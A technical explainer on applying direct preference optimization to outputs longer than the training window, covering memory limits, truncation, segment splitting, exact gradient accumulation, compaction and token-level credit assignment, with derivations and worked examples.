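# Training on preferences over outputs longer than the training window

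## How can a preference cover more text than training can read at once?

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons. A judge, either a person or another model, reads two outputs for the same prompt and marks one as better. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the preferred output and less likely to write text like the other. The method is popular partly because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one.

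Suppose a judge reads two research reports of 24,000 tokens each and prefers report A to report B. (A token, the unit of text a language model reads and writes, is a short word or a piece of a longer one.) The training run can hold only 8,000 tokens in one example, a limit called the training window. The verdict is a whole-output preference, which ranks one complete report above another and carries no information about their parts. The judge may have preferred A for its conclusion, for a table in the middle, or because B had one bad error on its last page. A trainer who can process only a third of each report at a time has to decide which text to apply the verdict to.

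### Why a model can write more than its training can process

Training needs far more memory per token than writing does. The training program runs the model over a text (the forward pass), then works backwards through the same computation (the backward pass) to find the gradient, which shows which way to adjust each parameter to lower the loss, the number that training tries to minimize. The backward pass needs the intermediate values, or activations, that the forward pass computed at every token, and the memory for them grows in proportion to the length of the text. Writing needs no backward pass, so the model keeps only a cache of keys and values, which later tokens use to draw on earlier ones.

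Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *StreamBP*, measured the memory needed to train a model of 4 billion parameters on a text of 8,192 tokens. Parameters and gradients took 16 gigabytes, and intermediate values took about 14 more, even with gradient checkpointing, a standard technique that discards most intermediate values and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. Preference training usually needs more memory because it works on two texts. *TeleBoost* (2026), a paper on training video generators, points out that the standard implementation of direct preference optimization (DPO) holds the intermediate values of both outputs at once, so peak memory grows with their combined size.

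Luo and colleagues also tested how long a sequence DPO could handle on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The models below are from the Qwen 3 family, and the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the full model. StreamBP is Luo and colleagues' method for computing the gradient piece by piece.

| Model size | Plain DPO | With checkpointing | With StreamBP |
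| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 3,500 tokens | 32,200 | 100,200 |
| 8 billion | 2,500 | 25,500 | 60,900 |
| 14 billion | 1,400 | 18,500 | 36,900 |
| 32 billion | 200 | 4,400 | 7,800 |

So the best of these methods gives a 32-billion-parameter model a window of about 8,000 tokens on one GPU. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of the Memory Barrier*, call 32,000 tokens a common practical limit for training on one GPU. More hardware raises the limit, and they mention an earlier project that used 256 GPUs to extend a model's context to four million tokens. Many windows are also much smaller than the hardware would allow. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source implementation, gives a default maximum of 1,024 tokens.

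Outputs have grown well past these figures. Anthropic lists a maximum of 128,000 tokens per output for its Claude Fable 5.1 model, released in September 2026. A model can also write a long text in several passes. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the models of that time stopped at around 2,000 words regardless of the length requested. They had GPT-4o draft a plan, then write one section per call with all the earlier sections in its input, and got coherent texts of about 20,000 words.

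Agents, which are models that use tools to work on a task over many steps, can cover even more text by condensing the record of their work as they go. In compaction, the agent writes a summary when the record nears the limit of the context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), then continues from the summary. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to do this, over millions of tokens in a single task. The agent in *ECHO* (2026) rebuilds its context from selected earlier turns instead of a summary. It has a working context of 32,000 tokens and can process up to 192,000 by rebuilding it five times.

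### The DPO loss

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of these, and since products of thousands of small numbers are awkward, trainers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

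Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the output, $T$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the output tokens before it. The result is the log-probability of the output, a negative number that is closer to zero when the text is more likely. For report A, it is a sum of 24,000 terms, each of which depends on all the text before it.

DPO compares two models. The model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, has adjustable parameters $\theta$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is fixed and is usually a copy of the first model from before preference training began. The log-ratio of a text is its log-probability under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is positive when the trained model is more likely than the reference model to write the text.

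The link from these quantities to a judge's verdict is the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for turning two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. Let $r(x, y)$ be the score, or reward, that output $y$ earns for prompt $x$. Let $y_w$ be the chosen output (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). Then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

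where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts.

Before DPO, trainers fitted a separate reward model to the judges' verdicts and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate model. Whatever the reward function is, the model that does best under it, drift penalty included, satisfies

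$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ is a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible output, but it is the same for both outputs and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The log-ratio, times $\beta$, can therefore stand in for the reward. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula and asking for the parameters that make the judges' actual verdicts most probable gives the DPO loss for one pair:

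$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of output $y$. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. The margin is the expression in square brackets, the log-ratio of the chosen text minus that of the rejected text. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference; Hugging Face's default is 0.1. When the reference model is a copy of the starting model, the margin starts at zero and the loss at about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 10 lowers the loss to 0.31.

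A margin of 10 could come from ten tokens of report A each gaining 1 in log-probability, or from all 24,000 gaining about 0.0004 each. The loss is the same in both cases.

### Credit assignment, outcome supervision and process supervision

Credit assignment means deciding how much each token or segment contributed to the judgment on the whole output. (A segment is a contiguous piece of an output, short enough to fit the training window.) In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write each training method's update as a sum over tokens, each with its own coefficient. The coefficient's sign determines whether the token becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates good examples, every coefficient is 1. To do better than treating all tokens alike, a trainer who has a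 judgment on the whole output needs some basis for giving tokens different coefficients.

Feedback can itself provide the basis for crediting particular parts of an output. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the finished output. In reinforcement learning terms, every token but the last gets a reward of zero, and the last gets the reward for the whole output. Process supervision gives feedback on each step or part, such as a mark for every step of a mathematical argument or every section of a report. A whole-output preference is a form of outcome supervision, so it doesn't show which parts deserve credit, even when the outputs are short. When the outputs are long, the training example may also not include the text that decided the preference.

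### Four procedures for outputs that do not fit

A trainer with a preference between two 24,000-token reports and a window of 8,000 can do one of four things.

1. **Truncation.** The trainer keeps as much as fits and drops the rest. Hugging Face's DPO software does this by default and keeps the beginning; an option to keep the end still exists, but the developers have marked it for removal. The limit covers prompt and output together, so a prompt of 500 tokens leaves room for the first 7,500 tokens of each report. Nearly 70% of the text that the judge read plays no part.

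2. **Splitting with inherited labels.** The trainer cuts each report into segments and copies the verdict onto every one: all segments of A count as chosen, all segments of B as rejected. This is the inherited label. No text goes to waste. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* describes a setting that splits long examples in this manner, but only for supervised fine-tuning, where there is no verdict to copy because each token's target is simply the token that comes next.

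3. **Exact accumulation.** The program processes the reports in pieces but computes the gradient for the whole pair. DPO makes this awkward, because its loss is not a sum of losses on the pieces: the function $\sigma$ applies to the total margin, which nobody knows until the last piece is in. The gradient does split, up to a single factor that depends on the total margin. StreamBP therefore adds up the margin and the unscaled gradient as it goes, and multiplies by that factor at the end. The keys and values of earlier text stay available throughout, and the result is mathematically the same as that of one pass over everything.

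4. **Compaction.** The model itself writes under the limit. In the procedure of Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, an agent that is running out of context receives an instruction to summarize its work, and then resumes from the summary and its last two steps. Each stretch of work, and each summary, becomes a segment for training, and all of them share one final reward.

Exact accumulation enlarges the training window rather than working within it, and seems the obvious choice where it is practical. *Out of the Memory Barrier* reports training a 7-billion-parameter model on sequences of four million tokens on one GPU, though with next-token training rather than DPO. It uses a related method that processes chunks in order and stores only the keys and values of earlier chunks. Other related methods save more resources by giving up exactness. *Training Long-Context LLMs Efficiently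 via Chunk-wise Optimization* (2025) presents both an exact version and an approximate one, whose language-modelling error is higher by less than 0.1.

Unlike the other methods, compaction shapes the output while the model is writing it, so a trainer cannot apply it afterwards to two reports that already exist in one piece. It also comes from reinforcement learning, where the feedback is typically a reward for a completed task rather than a comparison between two texts.

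### An unfitting label and lost context

Two things can go wrong when training handles a long output in parts, and it is easy to run them together.

When each segment inherits the label of its whole report, a segment can be mislabeled even if the judge chose the better report. Suppose report A won on its analysis, although its first 8,000 tokens misquote several sources and the opening of report B is careful. A's misquotations are then labeled as chosen and B's careful opening as rejected.

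A segment may also go into training without the text that came before it. For example, the last third of report A might begin with "the second of these estimates is too high". The model had the estimates in its context when it wrote that sentence. If the segment is trained on alone, the model learns to make the sentence more probable even when there are no estimates for it to refer to. Lost context is earlier text that a segment depended on when it was written but that is missing when the segment is used in training.

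*LongWriter* provides some indirect evidence that later parts of a long text depend on earlier ones, and that a plan is a poor substitute for the preceding text. Bai and colleagues tried a faster variant of their method in which GPT-4o wrote each section from the same plan, in parallel and without seeing the others. Coherence scores fell by 6%, and the overall quality score for texts of 4,000 to 20,000 words fell from 87.5 to 80.9. The experiment removed context during writing, not during training, so it does not measure how much training without that context would harm a model.

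Fixing one of these two errors does not necessarily fix the other. A trainer could include all the earlier text before a segment, as context only, and still give the segment the wrong label. Even if a judge labeled each segment separately and correctly, the trainer could still train on each one without the text before it.

Truncation that keeps the beginning loses no context, but the label may not fit the retained text, because the reason for the verdict may be in the part that was cut. Truncation that keeps the end risks both missing context and a label that doesn't fit, and it can also remove the prompt. Splitting the text into segments that inherit its label also risks both errors, unless the trainer supplies the earlier text with each segment. Exact accumulation avoids both, because the label stays on the complete text that the judge evaluated and every token keeps its preceding context.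 It leaves the problem of credit assignment within that text unsolved.

With compaction, the main worry is the label, since a useless detour gets the same reward as the step that solved the task. The agent resumes from a summary, so if the trainer presents that same summary in training, the segment that follows has the context the agent had when writing it. A summary that leaves out a crucial file path can still ruin the rest of the task, but training still matches the original situation because the agent didn't have the path then either.

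## How does DPO divide one preference among tokens?

Suppose the training window is large enough to hold reports A and B in full. No text is missing, and the verdict applies to exactly what the judge read. DPO still has to turn one verdict into adjustments at 48,000 token positions. The log-probability of an output is a sum over its tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum too:

$$h(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad h_t = \log p_t - \log p_t^{\text{ref}}$$

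Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to token $y_t$, and $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference model gives to it. Each term $h_t$ compares the two models at one position, after the same preceding text. *TLRS-DPO* (2026), a recent proposal for changing the loss, calls it the local deviation between them. DPO uses $\beta$ times the whole log-ratio as the output's reward, so researchers often call $\beta h_t$ the token's implicit reward, although that name may be less accurate than the algebra makes it seem.

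### One coefficient for the whole pair

To see what a single update does to each token, write $m$ for the margin and differentiate the loss. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The reference model is fixed, so its terms drop out:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

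Training moves the parameters against this gradient. This pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen report and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected report, all with the same coefficient, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the probability of the wrong verdict, B over A, under the model's implicit rewards. It starts at 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it falls to 0.27 at a margin of 10 and to 0.007 at a margin of 50, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training.

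The coefficient does not depend on a token's position. The misquotations in report A's opening get the same coefficient as the analysis that led the judge to prefer the report. Li, He and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of whole-output scores in general in *2D-DPO*. Cutting the reports into separate training examples would give each piece its own coefficient, but every token in a piece would still share it.

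Equal coefficients still produce unequal changes. A language model computes its probabilities from a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the gradient on the score of the token in the text is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. A token with probability 0.99 gets a gradient of 0.01 times the coefficient, and one with probability 0.2 gets 0.8 times. Updates are therefore larger for tokens to which the model gave low probability, which may have nothing to do with why the judge preferred A. If both reports open with the same words, the terms for those words cancel, so the comparison only has an effect from the first token at which the reports differ.

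Any finer credit has to come from repetition across pairs. All tokens share the model's parameters, so the pushes from thousands of pairs add up. A phrase that occurs about as often in winners as in losers is pushed up and down by similar amounts, while one that is more common in winners is pushed up overall. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes DPO as assuming that each token contributes equally to the quality of the output, and *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes it similarly. That is a fair description of the coefficient in one update, but in theory the log-ratios should differ between tokens by the end of training.

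### Log-ratios as changes in value

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the token log-ratios would be after ideal training. The original derivation of DPO treats a whole output as one action that earns one reward. They repeated it with every token as a separate action. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, and adding the token $y_t$ produces the next state, $s_{t+1}$. Each token may earn a reward $r(s_t, y_t)$ of its own, and the judge's preference depends on the sum of these over the output. The value $V(s)$ is the total reward still to come from state $s$ if the best possible model writes the rest, after subtracting the penalty for drifting from the reference model. For that best model, $\pi^*$, they show that

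$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the token's immediate reward plus the change it makes to the text's prospects. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is the advantage of an action, which measures how much better the action did than expected. So a token that has no immediate reward and leaves the prospects unchanged has a log-ratio of zero.

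With a judge who only sees finished reports, it is natural to put the whole reward at the end. A short derivation then gives a formula for the value. The DPO formula for the reward, turned around, gives the ideal model's probability of a complete output as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Adding this up over every possible continuation of an unfinished text $s$ gives the probability that the ideal model writes $s$ in the first place. Dividing by the reference model's probability of writing $s$, taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

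$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)} = V(s) - V(x), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \,\big|\, s\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\,\cdot \mid s]$ means the average over all the ways the reference model might finish the text. $V(x)$, the value before the first token, equals the $\beta \log Z(x)$ of the original derivation, and the value of a finished text is its reward. The left-hand side is a running total of token log-ratios, times $\beta$. The ideal credit for a segment is the left-hand side at its end minus the left-hand side at its start, which equals the change in value over the segment.

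*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves the same formula for the running total and uses the differences to score the steps of solutions to maths problems. The proof works for any training loss that represents the reward as a log-ratio, which includes DPO and also losses for single outputs marked right or wrong.

### A worked example

Let $\beta$ be 1, and let the final reward be 2 for a good ending and 0 for a bad one. Starting from the prompt alone, the reference model reaches a good ending half the time. The first segment of an output raises that chance to 0.9, and the rest of the output does reach the good ending. The values at the three points are

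$$V(\text{start}) = \log(0.5 + 0.5\,e^{2}) \approx 1.43, \qquad V(\text{middle}) = \log(0.1 + 0.9\,e^{2}) \approx 1.91, \qquad V(\text{end}) = 2$$

The first segment gets about 0.48 of credit and the rest gets about 0.09. The total, 0.57, is the final reward minus the 1.43 expected before the model wrote anything. If the second segment had spoiled the good start, its credit would have been 0 − 1.91 = −1.91, and the first segment would have kept its 0.48. The ideal rule therefore gives credit to a good opening even when the output fails.

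The split depends on $\beta$. The table applies the formula to the same output with other settings, and ends with the split that an ordinary average of the reward would give.

| $\beta$ | Credit for the first segment | Credit for the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary average | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Yuan and colleagues prove that, in general, the value approaches the average reward over the reference model's continuations as $\beta$ grows, and the highest reward still reachable as $\beta$ shrinks. With a small $\beta$, a segment that merely makes success more likely gets little credit, while one that rules success out is penalized by almost the full reward. Trainers use small values of $\beta$, such as Hugging Face's default of 0.1 or the 0.05 that Yuan and colleagues chose.

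Credit in this sense is also relative to the reference model. If the reference model would have written a passage anyway, the passage doesn't change the value and gets no credit, however much the judge liked it. A careful definition in report A might be essential to everything that follows and still have log-ratios near zero, because any competent model would have included it. Positive credit also has an upper limit, because no probability can exceed 1. A token to which the reference model gives probability 0.99 can have a log-ratio of at most about 0.01, while one with probability 0.05 can reach about 3. Negative credit has no lower limit.

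### Why the split remains open

The formula for the value holds for any two language models, trained or untrained, as long as $r$ is the reward implied by their log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues similarly observe that every language model is optimal for some reward function. The token credits are therefore always consistent with the model's implied reward. But only training can make that reward match what the judge valued, and it does so imperfectly in several ways.

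Even unlimited data would not fully determine the token rewards, because a judge's preference depends on their sum, and different token rewards can have the same sum. Suppose $\Phi$ is any function of the text so far that is zero for finished texts, and we add $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward of each token. Over a whole output, the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel, leaving only the value at the prompt, which is the same for both outputs. In the example above, setting $\Phi$ to 0.3 at the midpoint and to zero at the start changes the credits from 0.48 and 0.09 to 0.78 and −0.21. The total is still 0.57, so every preference is the same, but the second segment's credit is now negative.

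This operation is potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 leaves the best policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of rewards related in this way includes one that takes the form of a log-ratio. DPO can therefore represent any set of token rewards up to shaping, and it always picks the advantage among the equivalent versions. This convention is sensible because the advantage measures how each token changes the response's prospects, but no amount of preference data could show that it matches the judge's view of which passage deserved the credit. Zhao and colleagues, who build a training method on these log-ratios, acknowledge that they are using a convention and defend the log-ratios as reproducible for a given pair of models and useful in practice.

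Finite data doesn't determine even the log-ratios. If judges compared every possible output with every other, their verdicts would determine each output's reward up to a constant for the prompt, and therefore the ideal model and all its log-ratios. Real datasets contain far fewer comparisons. The verdict on reports A and B constrains only the margin, and the loss is the same however that margin is divided among the 48,000 log-ratios. The split depends on the model's architecture, its starting parameters and whatever the other training pairs have in common with this one. Those pairs can help a good deal in crediting the right tokens if many winning reports share the quality that decided this verdict, but not if that quality is peculiar to this pair.

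Training may not reach the optimum that the theorem describes. The loss $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ keeps falling toward zero as the margin $m$ grows but never reaches it, so a small dataset with consistent preferences may have no finite optimum. The log-ratios then depend on when training stops, and Zhao and colleagues find that the tokens with the largest log-ratios change considerably during training. Rafailov and colleagues write that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to that of the true reward. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attaches the same condition to its version of the theorem.

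A negative log-ratio in report A is also not necessarily a sign of blame, and is informative only in comparison with the log-ratios of other tokens. The average log-ratio over text that the reference model would write equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. This average can therefore never be positive, and it must fall as the trained model moves away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues saw this in a model they had fine-tuned on example summaries before DPO. The log-ratios of the chosen and rejected summaries both fell during training, even as the gap between them widened.

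### What the token credits of trained models look like

To test the idea, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO to summarize Reddit posts, then planted two errors in a correct summary of a post about a job offer. They changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. When they colored each token by its implicit reward, both errors stood out, while the other tokens kept roughly the same values as in the correct summary. The second error stood out even though it came after the first. The theory predicts this, because each error should receive a penalty for the further damage it does.

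Two more posts, with "busted knee" and "iPhone" as the planted errors, gave similar pictures. The whole test covered three short summaries and gave no error rate. Rafailov and colleagues call the results qualitative and ask for a larger study. Surprise could also explain the results, because the planted words were unexpected as well as wrong, and log-ratios are less stable where the reference model is unsure what comes next. Zhao and colleagues found that the variation in each token's implicit reward over the second half of training rose with the reference model's uncertainty, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Planting statements that are true but equally unexpected would show whether the errors or the surprise caused the pattern.

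A few months later, Jiang and colleagues got a much less favorable result for DPO when they compared it with their own variant, DPO-BMC. In DPO-BMC, a stronger model first edits the losing answer as little as possible until it matches the winning answer in quality, and the edited version replaces the winner in the pair. The loss then gives extra weight to the tokens that differ between the losing answer and its edited version, especially those the model finds improbable. The comparison used a held-out question that asks for the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and for the first number in the sorted list. DPO gave nearly uniform rewards across the tokens, though it marked down a few wrong ones, such as "13" in the losing answer. DPO-BMC gave clearly higher rewards to key words such as "descending order" and penalized the wrong tokens effectively.

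The evidence is again a colored figure, this time for a single pair of answers. Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), includes the same figure. Since DPO-BMC changes both the data and the loss, we can't tell from the figure which change sharpened the credits. The benchmark scores suggest that the data mattered at least as much as the loss. On question answering, plain DPO averaged 61.3% accuracy, the new weights alone 62.5%, the rewritten pairs alone 63.4%, and both together 65.1%. It makes sense that rewriting helps, because when two answers share most of their text, the preference is mainly about the few places where they differ, and there are fewer plausible ways to split the credit.

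Jiang and colleagues also compared total rewards for whole answers on a held-out set. DPO gave the better answer a higher total reward in 72.19% of pairs, and DPO-BMC did so in 73.60%. The two models are therefore almost equally good at identifying the better answer, even though their token credits look very different in the figure. We would expect this if many ways of splitting credit among tokens give the same total, and it means that accuracy on whole answers is a poor guide to the quality of token credit.

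They also found that, within a wrong phrase in the rewritten pairs, the model typically gave the first token a low probability and the following tokens much higher ones, because those tokens fit what came before. The theory predicts a similar pattern for credit, in which the value of a text drops at the token that starts the mistake and changes little at later tokens that only complete it. A method that blames every token of a bad passage equally would contradict this prediction.

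Two studies from 2025 show more serious failures, though again by example. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) shows a maths problem for which a DPO model gave large rewards to line breaks in both the chosen and the rejected answer, but not to the dollar amounts that the solution depended on. Zhao and colleagues believe that such noise occurs early in training and is not a lasting flaw of the log-ratios. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the task of turning questions into SQL, the language of database queries. One model gave an exceptionally high reward to a wrong token in a query that would not run, and that token appeared nowhere in the training data. A preference can only constrain sums over tokens that occur in the pairs, so a token that doesn't occur in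 them can end up with almost any credit.

Liu and colleagues also found evidence that this happened in more than one case. During DPO training, they had the model write new queries and recorded the average implicit reward it gave them. The reward kept rising after the share of correct queries had peaked and begun to fall. By the end, 19.6% of the queries would not run, against 2.0% before DPO. When the training pairs contained step-by-step reasoning as well as the final query, the implicit reward levelled off together with accuracy, and the share of queries that would not run fell from 7.6% to 5.1%. With the same loss, then, the implicit reward was misleading without the reasoning and fairly reliable with it. But these are averages over whole queries, so they don't measure whether the credit within a query is right.

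Measuring how credit is divided within an output requires reference scores for its tokens or steps. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 score the individual tokens of 1,000 samples. In the chosen answers of an instruction-following dataset, 35.6% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the total reward, and in a question-answering dataset, half the tokens accounted for more than 80%. If GPT-4's scores are roughly right, the credits in Jiang and colleagues' figure are too close to uniform, but the important tokens are also a larger share of the output than they would be if one fatal error on the last page decided the preference.

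The largest quantitative test of log-ratio credit is in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues trained models on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, labeled only by whether the final answer was right. They scored each step of a new solution by its log-ratio, gave the solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, and picked the highest-scoring of up to 64 attempts. DPO was one of four losses they tried. With less than 1/38 of the training data, all four beat their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, a method that estimates the quality of each step by generating many continuations from it. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to their training brought no further gain. These results are good evidence that the step scores contain useful information.

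A scorer can pick the best solution without being able to find the mistake in a bad one, however, and *SCAN* (2025), a paper on training step scorers, tests the two abilities separately. It tests mistake-finding with ProcessBench, a benchmark of maths solutions in which the scorer has to identify the first wrong step or recognize that there is none. Yuan and colleagues' experiment measures only the ability to pick solutions. A test like ProcessBench also requires a first wrong step that experts can agree on, which is usually possible for a proof but often not for a 24,000-token research report.

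## What changes when the output is cut into segments?

Cutting a report into segments need not change its training at all. Because log-ratios are sums over tokens, the margin of a pair is also a sum over its segments:

$$m = m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n$$

Here $m_i$ is the log-ratio of segment $i$ of the chosen report minus that of segment $i$ of the rejected one. DPO applies $-\log\sigma$, which is nonlinear, so the result depends on whether the trainer sums over segments before or after applying it. Suppose for now that each segment keeps its preceding text.

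### One pair, three procedures

For example, two reports, A and B, might each be cut into three segments of 8,000 tokens. Partway through training, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the segment margins might be 30, −10 and 0, for a total margin of 20. Relative to the reference, the model has then shifted strongly toward A's opening over B's, somewhat toward B's middle over A's, and toward neither ending.

Whole-output DPO computes a single factor, $\sigma(-0.1 \times 20) = \sigma(-2) = 0.119$, and applies it to every token in both reports. With separate segment losses, the three pairs of segments become three training examples that inherit their labels from the full reports, and each pair has its own factor. Truncation keeps only the opening of each report. The table gives the factor for each segment. All three procedures then multiply this factor by $\beta$.

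| Procedure | Opening (margin 30) | Middle (margin −10) | Ending (margin 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-output DPO | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Separate segment losses | 0.047 | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| Truncation to the opening | 0.047 | none | none |

With separate losses, the middle gets about 15 times the push of the opening. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m_i)$ rises as $m_i$ falls, so the push is always largest where the model favors the chosen text least. This helps if the model is wrong about the middle, but A may have won in spite of its middle. If other pairs have correctly taught the model to prefer text like B's middle, the margin of −10 is correct, and the largest push in the table acts to reverse it. Whole-output DPO pushes the middle in the same direction, but no harder than the other segments, and the push shrinks as the total margin grows.

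Truncation gives the opening a smaller factor than whole-output DPO, because the opening's margin is larger than the margin of the whole output. If the segment with margin −10 had come first, truncation would have given that segment a factor of 0.731.

### The same first step, then different targets

The gradients of the two losses show where they part:

$$\nabla\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta \textstyle\sum_i m_i\big)\Big] = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\sum_i \nabla m_i, \qquad \nabla\Big[\sum_i -\log\sigma(\beta m_i)\Big] = -\beta\sum_i \sigma(-\beta m_i)\,\nabla m_i$$

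At the first step the model equals its reference, so every margin is zero and every factor is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The two gradients are then identical. (A trainer who averages the segment losses instead of summing them gets a gradient one third the size, in the same direction.)

The whole-output and separate factors diverge after the first update. If that update raises each segment's margin to 1, the whole-output factor falls to $\sigma(-0.3) = 0.426$, but the separate factors fall only to $\sigma(-0.1) = 0.475$. The gap grows with the number of segments. With 24 segments of 1,000 tokens, each with a margin of 1, the factors are 0.083 and 0.475. Separate losses therefore keep making large updates long after those from whole-output DPO have shrunk, and the same $\beta$ allows much more drift from the reference model.

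Later in training, the two losses can even disagree about which of two models is better:

| Segment margins | Whole-output loss | Sum of segment losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60, −30, 0 | 0.05 | 3.74 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.20 | 1.42 |

The whole-output loss is low whenever the total margin is large, so a big lead in one part can make up for a deficit in another. The summed loss is low only when every segment has a clearly positive margin. That target is reasonable if report A is more clearly written from start to finish, but if A has a better opening and a worse middle, a model with uneven margins may be closer to the truth.

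The summed loss is an upper bound on the whole-output loss. With $a_i = e^{-\beta m_i}$, the segment losses add up to $\log[(1+a_1)(1+a_2)(1+a_3)]$, and the whole-output loss is $\log(1+a_1a_2a_3)$. Multiplying out the brackets gives $1+a_1a_2a_3$ plus other positive terms, so the summed loss is always larger. Driving it toward zero also drives the whole-output loss toward zero, but the reverse does not hold.

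Preference training for image generators uses a similar bound. A diffusion model produces an image in hundreds of small steps, and a loss on the whole path would need log-probabilities for all of them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the curve of $-\log\sigma$ bends upward, so an average of suitably scaled per-step losses is never lower than the loss on the whole path. Training can then use one random step at a time. But the bound can be loose. For margins of 30, −10 and 0, the corresponding average is 1.25, while the whole-output loss is 0.13.

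*HiPO* (Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues, 2026) applied a separate loss to each segment of a language model's output. GPT-4.1 rewrote each answer in a set of Stack Exchange maths questions as three segments: a restated question, a chain of reasoning and a final answer. Each segment inherited the label of the full answer and kept the preceding text as context. The training loss was a weighted sum of the three segment losses and the whole-output loss. After the last stage of training, Qwen2.5-7B did better with this method than with plain DPO on four of five benchmarks, scoring 90.1% against 77.8% on grade-school problems. Llama-3.1-8B did better on two and worse on three.

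It's hard to attribute the gains to the separate losses, because plain DPO used the original answers instead of the rewritten ones, and the segment runs went through several stages with different weights. The choice of segment does matter, since training on the final-answer segment alone lowered Qwen's average by about 6 points. Kachroo and colleagues split these sequences, which had at most 512 tokens, to control what training emphasized, not to save memory.

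### Later segments start from different places

Separate losses would have another problem even if A were better than B throughout. The normalizing term $Z(x)$ cancels in DPO only because both outputs answer the same prompt. But the effective prompt for the middle of report A is the user's request plus A's opening, while for the middle of B it is the request plus B's opening. The normalizing terms therefore differ and don't cancel.

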